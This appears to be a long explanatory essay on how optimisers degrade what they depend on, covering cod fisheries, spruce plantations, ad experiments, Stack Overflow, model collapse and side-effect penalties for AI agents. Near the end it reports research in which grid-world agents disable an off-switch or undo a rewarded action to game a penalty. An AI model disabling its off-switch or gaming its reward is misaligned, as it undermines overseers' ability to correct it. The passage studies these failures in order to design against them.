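Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline to rising fishing mortality. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) found no detectable drop in the number of young fish joining six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%, so a shortage of young fish is an unlikely explanation.

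But reported catches were too small to account for how abruptly cod disappeared from the surveys in 1990 and 1991. The water was also exceptionally cold, and American plaice, a lightly fished flatfish, went through many of the same changes as the cod. The plaice are a rough comparison group, and their changes suggest that something besides fishing affected the cod.

Regular, Skanes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, attribute much of the loss to natural deaths. In their model, the natural mortality rate of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At 0.4, natural causes alone would kill a third of these fish in a year, and at 2.5 they would kill 92%. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991, and many cod may have starved as a result. But the model relies partly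 on fishermen returning the tags from marked fish. If crews caught cod illegally and threw the tags away, the model would count those deaths as natural. Regular and colleagues acknowledge that unreported catches may explain part of the peak.

Either way, the quotas were too high. A stock whose food is disappearing can support less fishing than before, but officials let the fishing rate rise.

### The stock now

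The spawning stock was down to about 26,000 tonnes in 2005, thirteen years after the closure. It then grew, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates it at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. The department places the stock in its "Healthy Zone", with a 70% probability that this classification is correct.

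Part of this improvement comes from changes to the limit that marks the critical zone. The department now sets that limit at 40% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield, and the healthy zone begins at 80%. Under an older definition, the 2021 stock was at 52% of the limit. Under the new one, it was at 116%, although the estimated number of fish had hardly changed. Scientists have since lowered the limit. If it were still 276,000 tonnes, as in 2024, the healthy zone would begin at 552,000 tonnes and the 2026 stock would fall just short. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the growth in fish justifies.

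Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the latest increase. The department projects that if about 64,000 tonnes are removed each year, there is a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, but only a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone.

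### Spruce plantations in Germany

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony set out to produce a steady yield of timber indefinitely. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes how they measured sample trees, calculated how much wood a hectare would grow, and replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of one species, often Norway spruce. Workers could plant, thin and fell these plantations to a timetable, and the first crop grew very well.

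Villagers immediately lost the grazing, fodder, firewood and medicines that the old woods had provided, none of which appeared in the foresters' accounts. This loss did not depend on whether timber yields later fell.

The claim about timber is harder to establish. Spruce takes 80 years or more to mature, so it took about a century for any problem to become clear. Scott relied on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly reduced production by 20% to 30%. Plochmann attributed the decline to growing only spruce, which he said disrupted the cycle that returns nutrients to the soil. Foresters tried to replace what the plantations had lost. Scott describes them putting up nest boxes for birds and raising ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after, while still planting a single species (quoted in Cox 2016, *The Pathology of Command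 and Control*).

Forestry research supports a narrower claim than Scott's. In 1923 Eilhard Wiedemann reported poor growth in many later spruce stands in Saxony. But the forester Julian Evans, who reviewed the evidence in the 1990s, concluded that the main cause was planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He also found that young stands in the region were by then growing faster than their predecessors had. A 1961 Danish study compared first and second generations of spruce and found no general decline. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues analysed experimental plots in central Europe measured since the 1870s and found that spruce stands were adding about 10% more wood a year than comparable stands had in 1960.

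These results do not show that repeated planting is harmless. Warmer weather, more carbon dioxide, and nitrogen from air pollution all speed up growth and could hide damage to the soil. The early declines could also have had other causes, such as drought and the old practice of raking up fallen leaves and needles for animal bedding, which removed nutrients. To separate these causes, foresters would have needed to grow spruce and mixed woodland side by side on similar land for several generations.

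Scott also wrote that Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst cases. The word became common only in the 1980s, when people used it for damage they blamed mainly on air pollution.

The evidence that spruce plantations are vulnerable to shocks is better. After the droughts of 2018 to 2020, bark beetles multiplied in weakened spruce. Frank Thonfeld and colleagues used satellite images to estimate that Germany lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover between January 2018 and April 2021, nearly 5% of its forest. Spruce stands were the worst affected. Beetles also kill spruce in natural forests, but large areas of one species on warm, dry sites gave them far more food.

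If spruce did exhaust the soil, the foresters made the mistake because they did not know it would, since their objective required fertile soil and they planned for the long term. Competition contributed little to the mistake, because states and large landowners controlled much of the land.

### Holling and Meffe's general claim

The ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argued that such cases have a common cause. Managers want a steady output, so they suppress floods, fires, pests and other natural variation. This works at first, but it reduces the system's *resilience*, meaning how large a shock it can absorb before it changes into something different. Engineers often use the word for how quickly a system returns to normal. A managed forest can be resilient in the engineers' sense, recovering quickly from small disturbances,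 while becoming less able to survive a large one.

Holling had for years studied the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. In a young forest, birds and other predators find the caterpillars easily and keep them rare. As the trees grow, the same number of caterpillars is spread through more foliage, and predators catch fewer of them. Eventually the caterpillars multiply faster than predators can eat them, and strip and kill the mature trees. Young trees replace the dead ones, and the cycle starts again.

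Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and Holling (1978) expressed this in an equation for the growth of the budworm population, B:

rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²).

The first part is logistic growth, as in the fishery model. The second is the number of prey that predators eat, which levels off at a maximum of β. Predators eat half that number when the prey population is α, which rises in proportion to the foliage. If K is 20 times α, an outbreak starts when rα/β rises above about 0.53 and ends when it falls below about 0.20. With r and β fixed, the forest must lose more than 60% of the foliage it had when the outbreak started before predators can end the outbreak.

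From the 1950s, foresters in New Brunswick sprayed insecticide to save the trees. Spraying kills caterpillars but leaves as much foliage as before, so the conditions for an outbreak remain and the caterpillars multiply again whenever spraying stops. Meanwhile, more of the forest reaches the vulnerable age together, and sawmills and pulp mills come to depend on it, which makes it harder to stop spraying. Holling (1981), in *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience*, concluded that spraying had prevented sudden losses of trees in the short term but had left the forest open to larger and costlier outbreaks than any before. He found the same pattern where people put out every forest fire and let fuel build up.

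This explanation of the budworm may be wrong. In 1984 the entomologist Tomo Royama reanalysed the New Brunswick records and argued that budworm numbers rise and fall in a slow cycle driven by parasites, probably disease, and other causes of death that he could not identify. He rejected predation and food shortage as causes of the cycle. If he was right, spraying may have saved trees without doing much to prolong the outbreak. Nobody can compare New Brunswick with an identical province that was not sprayed, but experiments that leave some similar stands unsprayed could help settle the question.

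Cox objects more broadly that managing for one goal can preserve everything the goal needs. The American Endangered Species Act partly relies on this, since protecting one species usually means protecting its habitat. Holling and Meffe's argument applies when the system needs something that managers do not know about or cannot measure. They recommend keeping critical kinds and ranges of natural variation, but managers must still work out which ones are critical.

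The cod quotas partly support the argument. Between 1984 and 1990 officials kept the catch fairly steady while the stock fell, so boats took a growing share of the fish. Following the F₀.₁ rule would have made catches vary more but kept the stock steadier.

### Fisheries that recovered

Many fisheries have done much better. In 2020 Ray Hilborn and colleagues collected scientific assessments of stocks that supply about half of the world's marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and above the target levels the researchers used. In regions with less developed management, fishing rates were about three times as high and stocks about half as large. In the United States, the federal fisheries agency counted 50 stocks that had recovered from overfishing between 2000 and 2023.

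The UN Food and Agriculture Organization reported in 2025 that 35.5% of the 2,570 fish stocks it assessed worldwide were overfished. Larger stocks tended to be in better condition, so 77% of the catch came from sustainably fished stocks. In the northeast Pacific, where management is strict, 93% of stocks were fished sustainably, compared with only 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where many countries share the fish.

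Managers of the successful fisheries also usually work to a single number, often the maximum sustainable yield. A narrow objective therefore need not destroy a stock if it includes future yield and managers measure the stock well, limit the catch and enforce the limit. The number does not measure seabirds caught on hooks or damage to the seabed, so fishing can cause these losses even while the stock stays healthy.

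Comparisons between regions can mislead because countries that assess their fish stocks also tend to be richer and better at enforcing laws. Stocks usually get a recovery plan when they are at a low point, and some would have recovered without one. In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham made a more careful comparison, using catch records from more than 11,000 fisheries. Some of these fisheries had divided their quota into guaranteed shares, so fishermen no longer had to race one another for it. By 2003, the proportion of these fisheries that had collapsed was about half that of the others. Costello and colleagues tried to account for differences between the two groups, but fishermen who agree to share a quota may already be better at cooperating.

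Cutting the catch doesn't always bring fish back. Cod on the southern Scotian Shelf and in the Bay of Fundy remain at 24% of their critical limit, although boats landed only 466 tonnes in the 2024–25 season, the lowest on record and well below the quota set by Fisheries and Oceans Canada. Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that another stock, south of Newfoundland and beside the recovering northern cod, is at its lowest level ever. The state of these neighbouring stocks suggests that food, temperature and natural deaths also decide whether a depleted stock grows back, so a study of the northern cod alone might wrongly credit the closure with the whole recovery.

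## Records: online platforms and AI systems that draw on public knowledge

Websites can run controlled experiments, which nobody can do with quotas in the northern cod fishery. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compares what they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. A change that raises income during the test but drives people away after it ends could therefore pass.

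### Google's advertising experiments

Google's search business earns money when people click on ads. The writer Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes the formula that the company's researchers used:

revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click.

A search engine can immediately increase the number of ads per search, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which lowers the number of clicks per ad. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness*, and they call the opposite change, a growing readiness to click, *ads sightedness*. Attention to ads is therefore a little like a renewable resource that careless use depletes and restraint allows to recover.

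Suppose that 1,000 searches normally bring 100 clicks on ads. Google adds more ads, and clicks jump to 120. Over the following months people learn to ignore the ads, and clicks settle at 90. If half of that 30-click drop happens in the first 60 days, clicks will still be at about 116 when a two-week test ends, and the extra ads will look like a success.

A longer test isn't enough by itself, because the immediate effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the site, which can hide the smaller learned effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the two effects. In one, Google shows a group extra ads for several months and then shows everybody the same ads. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the group learned earlier. But this method gives no result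 until the end of the test.

The other design adds a group that sees the extra ads for only one day. Google draws a new one-day group every day from users who normally see the usual ads. On any given day, this group and the long-term group see the same ads, so a difference in their clicks reflects the ads they saw before. In the example, the usual group clicks 100 times, the one-day group 120 times and the long-term group eventually 90 times. The immediate effect is a gain of 20 clicks, and the learned effect is a loss of 30.

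Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute these shifts to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages they linked to. The team used its long studies, which usually lasted about three months, to build a model that predicts the learned effect from measurements in a short test.

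Google then changed what it optimised. It had used short-term measures of user satisfaction as a rough guide to long-term effects until it could measure those effects. In 2011 it altered the formula that decides which ads appear to account for how showing an ad would affect users later. The researchers also built their predictions into the overall score for judging new experiments. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and the researchers estimated that this would increase revenue in the long run.

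This is good evidence for the view that a competent optimiser protects what its objective depends on. But Google was well placed to do so, because it alone controls its results page and could expect to keep much of the benefit. Its researchers also published few absolute figures, and the revenue gain is their own estimate.

The damage they measured was also limited. They found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. Gwern suspects a much larger effect and infers that halving the ads may have led people to make 50% to 70% more searches. But that calculation uses the full halving of ads and the rise in clicks after only one of the launches that produced that halving. It also assumes the price of a click stayed the same, although advertisers may bid more when fewer ad slots are available.

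### When more ads still pay

The music service Pandora ran a longer experiment from 2014 to 2016, giving almost 35 million listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people listened less when they heard more ads, and that the long-run effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. In an earlier version of the study, which Gwern quotes, each extra ad per hour cut listening by about 2%. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether.

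Yet the extra ads probably still increased Pandora's revenue. The group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour, compared with the usual 3.6, and listened 2.8% less, so it heard about a third more ads in total. Unless advertisers paid much less for each ad, this more than made up for the lost listening. The heavier ad load also led more people to pay for the version without ads. A company that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to play fewer ads.

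Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied the same trade-off in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. In Gwern's reading, extra ads discouraged people from using the feed but hardly changed net revenue.

Facebook's users seem even harder to drive away. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 American users a browser extension. For some, it hid 82% of the ads, but they spent only 6% more time on the site, and the effect on their overall use remained small over 19 weeks. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who use Facebook mainly on their phones might respond differently. But a nine-year experiment on Facebook, cited in the paper, found a similarly weak response.

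For other users, the extension replaced their ads with the same number of ads chosen for someone else. In the long run, these users spent 13% less time on Facebook. Ad quality mattered, as it did at Google, and here it mattered more than the number of ads.

### Notifications and clickbait

Platforms can also lose users by choosing content that attracts clicks but disappoints people afterwards. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos only by expected clicks and began to count how long people watched. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long term. Sigerson and colleagues collect several tests in which the early result pointed in the wrong direction:

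| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Time on the site fell | After a year, time on the site was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait | After a month, people viewed about 0.4% more items | After two years, people were less active overall |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
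| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into rewording their searches | People came back less often |

A company that judged Bing by the number of searches could mistake users' extra effort for success. The clickbait test is the clearest case of an optimiser damaging what it depends on, because the same measures of activity rose at first and later fell.

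Such reversals are rare, however. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft looked for a test in which a statistically significant gain had become a significant loss, or the reverse, and found none. *Evaluating for the Long Term* reports that its 26 specialist contributors mostly agreed that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting reading. They said reversals are more common in content quality, pricing, and games that charge players too aggressively.

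This reassurance is limited because companies run few long tests and usually stop a test early if the change is obviously harmful. The specialists also did not consider the combined effect of many changes. If a platform made 100 changes and each drove away 0.05% of its users, ordinary tests would not detect the individual losses, but together the changes would drive away about 5% of its users.

A platform that measures the right thing can do better for both itself and its users. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a system that predicts how each notification will affect later behaviour. In a test on real users, the best version sent fewer notifications, and people opened a larger share of them and used the service on more days. The number of returning users is still a proxy, since people may return every day to a site that does them no good.

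### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Language models were trained partly on its archive of about 24 million questions, and they now answer many of the same questions in private. ChatGPT became available to most of the world on 30 November 2022, so researchers could not compare randomly chosen groups with and without it.

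del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used four other question sites for comparison. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom lived where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two dealt with mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The researchers measured how far Stack Overflow's activity fell relative to these sites, after allowing for each site's earlier trend.

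Weekly posts fell by an average of about 16% over the first six months, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 25%. The effect grew over time. The final version of the study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), reports a drop of about 25% within six months.

Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT had not replaced only dull or repetitive questions, since losing those should have raised the average. The fall in posts was larger for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, where language models have more examples to learn from. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, reports a similar decline but no effect on Reddit forums about overlapping topics. The difference suggests that ChatGPT replaced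 requests for answers more readily than it replaced conversation.

Since then, new questions have almost stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
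| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The totals leave out deleted questions, which probably makes the real decline slightly steeper.

Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that monthly questions peaked long before generative AI, and many users had complained about unfriendly moderators. But that earlier decline cannot explain the later collapse. If posts had kept falling at their 2016 to 2022 rate, the site would still have received roughly 15,000 questions a week in July 2026, instead of about 325.

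Nobody can say exactly how much of that gap AI caused. The four comparison sites are less useful now, because newer models are good at mathematics and Chinese programmers have capable models of their own. A question site can also keep shrinking once it starts, because experts stop visiting when there are few questions to answer.

Stack Overflow has clearly been damaged. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues predicted that a shortage of open data would limit future AI models, but so far the models that learned from the site have become better at coding. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models try to fix real software faults. The best model solved about 2% of the problems in early results and 74% by early 2026. Some of this gain is misleading because models had seen some of the problems in training, but programmers' rapid adoption of AI tools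 also suggests that the tools have improved.

AI companies have found sources of practice and feedback besides public answers. They can run a model's code to check whether it works, and they can learn from their users' conversations. Like the employer that replaces trained workers with machines, they then have less reason to worry about whether public answers keep coming. The loss falls on people who want to learn from those answers, and on smaller AI developers. Only OpenAI, for example, can learn from what people tell ChatGPT.

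### Visits to publishers and Wikipedia

Search engines used to answer most questions by sending people to other websites. Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. The summary draws on websites that may lose visitors because of it.

The best measurement comes from a randomised experiment with 1,065 people who used Chrome on desktop computers. PPC Land reports that clicks through to other websites fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared, and that people did not rate their experience measurably better. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, estimated a 58% drop for the top-ranking pages. The randomised result is more reliable than the Ahrefs estimate because searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. Google replies that the remaining clicks are more valuable, which the experiment does not settle because it counted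 visits without measuring their value.

A publisher's total loss is smaller than 40%, since many searches produce no summary. If a third of a site's search visits came from searches that now produce a summary, the site would lose about 13% of its search visits. Index Exchange, an online advertising company, recorded that opportunities to show an ad fell at 69% of its publishers during 2025, with an average fall of 14%. Health and education sites did worst. Some sites lost far more, and Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, closed after 21 years. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, because publishers also lose visitors when social networks or search rankings change.

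The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, estimated that the site's human traffic fell by 8% in a year, although total traffic rose because automated programs copied more pages. The estimate depends on how well the foundation can tell people from programs. The foundation warned that fewer readers could mean fewer volunteer editors and donors. Losing them would damage the encyclopedia, but this loss is only a prediction, and a fall in visits is not evidence that the articles have got worse.

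Publishers have already lost visits, but Google's summaries would get worse only if publishers responded by writing less or blocking Google, and nothing replaced the lost material.

### How AI could undermine free software

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and use without paying. Most new programs rely on open-source packages that other people maintain. Some maintainers earn money indirectly, for instance when someone reading the documentation buys an extra feature or hires them. Others gain a reputation that helps their careers.

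In *vibe coding*, a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing the packages and reading their instructions itself. People can then use more free software while giving its maintainers less attention. Koren and colleagues built an economic model to see which effect is stronger.

In their model, a developer releases a package if the reward from its users covers the cost of preparing and maintaining it. The number of packages is

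N = π/(τΛ^σ),

where π is the average reward per user and τ is the cost of sharing a package. Λ depends on how much packages vary in quality, and σ measures how easily users can replace one package with another. If the reward per user halves, so does the number of packages.

AI also makes each package more useful. If a share v of use goes through AI, usefulness rises by a factor of (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. Suppose that AI-assisted users bring maintainers nothing, so that π falls in proportion to direct use. In the simplest version of the model, where developers do not need old software to write new software, the total benefit to users changes by a factor of

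(1 − v)^(1/σ − 1/θ).

This is below 1, meaning users end up worse off, only if θ is larger than σ. Koren and colleagues assume that it is, because two ways of using the same package seem to be closer substitutes than two different packages. The table shows what happens when half of all use goes through AI and θ is 3.5, a value from one of their illustrations. The values of σ are invented.

| | Packages hard to replace (σ = 2) | Packages easy to replace (σ = 5) |
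|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of each package | +22% | +22% |
| Number of packages | −50% | −50% |
| Effect of having less choice | −29% | −13% |
| Total benefit to users | −14% | +6% |

In the full model, developers use existing packages to build new ones. This reuse makes the final gain or loss larger but does not turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

The assumption about rewards matters just as much. When σ is 2, users break even if maintainers earn about 35% as much from an AI-assisted user as from a direct one. But Koren and colleagues calculate that the supply of free software would stay at its present level only if the average reward per user stayed close to what it is now.

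AI could also change how much work sharing takes. If it halved the work of documenting and maintaining a package, the number of packages would stay the same even though the reward for sharing had halved. Their average quality would fall, however, because fewer developers would start projects and easier sharing would lead them to release weaker ones. Users would then keep only part of the 22% gain, or none of it. AI could instead make sharing more work by flooding maintainers with useless bug reports. The model also applies less well to packages that large companies pay their own staff to maintain, because those projects don't depend on website visitors.

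The model predicts that while only professional developers use AI and everyone still visits the projects directly, the number of packages stays the same and their average quality rises.

The evidence so far covers only part of the process, and a general decline in the supply or quality of free software remains a prediction. Tailwind CSS is a popular free toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This fits the prediction that use can grow while reward falls, though it is one company's account and other things may have hurt its sales. Google and the web company Vercel then offered sponsorship, which suggests that firms sometimes support a source they rely on once its problems become public.

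### Training on AI-generated data

As AI-written text spreads across the web, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that this can cause *model collapse*, in which each generation of models represents the original human data less accurately than the one before.

When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual bird, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't mention the bird. In that case, if the model reproduces only what was in its sample, the bird will also be missing from everything it writes, and a later model trained only on that text cannot recover it. Over successive generations, common things become more dominant and small errors build up.

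Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They trained a second model on its output, a third on the second model's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

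Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that AI developers do not normally throw away their old data. They trained successive models either on new AI-generated data alone or on that data plus everything collected before. In experiments with text, images and molecules, replacing the old data made later models worse, but keeping it prevented collapse.

They also proved the difference for a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, the error is never more than

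1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error, however many generations there are (π here is the usual 3.14). The fourth batch of data, for example, makes up only a quarter of the pile, so its new errors have a quarter of the influence. The error measures squared distances, so they add only a sixteenth.

Later work mostly supports a middle position. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that models get worse slowly instead of collapsing when developers accumulate data but can train on only a fixed amount of it each time. Using a simplified model, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found that adding more training data may eventually stop helping if even a small fixed share of it is AI-generated and of lower quality. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers were using "model collapse" in eight senses, and that the most catastrophic versions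 rely on unrealistic conditions.

AI developers also choose which generated text to keep. They can discard computer programs that fail their tests and wrong mathematical answers, so the next model learns from better examples than the last one typically produced. Microsoft's Phi-4 model, released in December 2024, did well for its size after training on data that was more than half generated or rewritten by AI. Models have continued to improve through 2026. Collapse has happened in laboratories, under conditions that developers can avoid, but it has not visibly reduced the value of the leading commercial models.

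Keeping old data does not make up for Stack Overflow's decline, because the archive still explains the programming tools of 2015 but contains very few questions about tools released in 2026. Models may learn about the newer tools from official documentation, from running code and from private conversations with users. Researchers could test whether these sources are enough by comparing how well models handle equally well-documented tools released before and after 2022. If models did much worse on the newer tools, that would be direct evidence that AI had begun to erode a source it still needed.

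## Proposed remedies and how they have fared in tests

An optimiser can degrade its environment because its objective omits something, because it gives too little weight to the future, or because rivals would take whatever it spared. Penalties for changing the environment, revisions of the objective and limits on optimisation mainly address omissions. Payments for upkeep can also offset the low weight given to the future, while prices and shared rules address competition.

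### Penalising change

Nobody can list everything that a robot carrying a box across a room should leave alone. Designers could instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world from the robot's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the result as

r − βd,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The right weight still lets the agent make the changes its task requires. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase.

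To measure the change, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*. The reachability of situation y from situation x, R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there, less if getting there takes longer, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N possible situations:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; y) − R(now; y), 0).

Breaking a hundred vases makes more situations unreachable than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. In the fishery, catching the last breeding fish would make every well-stocked state of the sea permanently unreachable. Reducing the stock from 500 tonnes to 300 would incur a much smaller penalty, because the fish could grow back. The penalty therefore does more to prevent extinction than to protect the yearly catch.

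An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started work. But this baseline also penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but it took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. A fishing company's agent with this baseline would have a similar reason to obstruct other fleets.

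Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counted as a continuing change. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

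The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Designers still have to predict the later effects of both choices, because a vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break immediately. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

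### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Computing relative reachability in full means checking every pair of situations, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which uses a set of additional goals instead. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could get for additional goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

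R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The fraction is the change in the agent's ability to pursue the additional goals, relative to the ability it would have if it did nothing. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a box and has three additional goals, each currently worth 10. The quickest route breaks a vase that one of those goals requires, so the value of that goal falls to 0 and the fraction is 10/30. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.22. Going round it takes five more steps, which lowers the reward by about 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.99 a step, so the robot goes round. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.03, so the robot breaks the vase.

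Setting λ too high stops the agent from doing its task. In the tests, finishing the task ended the game, so the agent could pursue nothing else afterwards. This made the fraction 1 and the reward for finishing 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. This matters when people want to switch an agent off, because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps the ability to pursue almost any goal. Penalising gains should also discourage agents from acquiring resources as a means to other goals. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can hinder improvements that people want.

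Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
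| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch, because it only compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step. With the study's discount factor of 0.996, staying on for ever is worth 250 to an agent whose additional goal is to stay on. But the agent could still disable the switch after waiting, so the comparison gave a difference of only 1.

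The additional goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues infer that the ability to achieve one goal usually comes with the ability to achieve others, so protecting that ability for a few arbitrary goals tends to protect it for the goal the designers failed to specify.

### Larger worlds and language models

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The paper concluded that both kinds of penalty needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on this test with a single additional goal, which a program had derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed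 green patterns unrelated to its task.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty than AUP's, applied to any difference from the starting grid, prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks where the world stayed still. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward, so a poor baseline hurt performance in a large world too.

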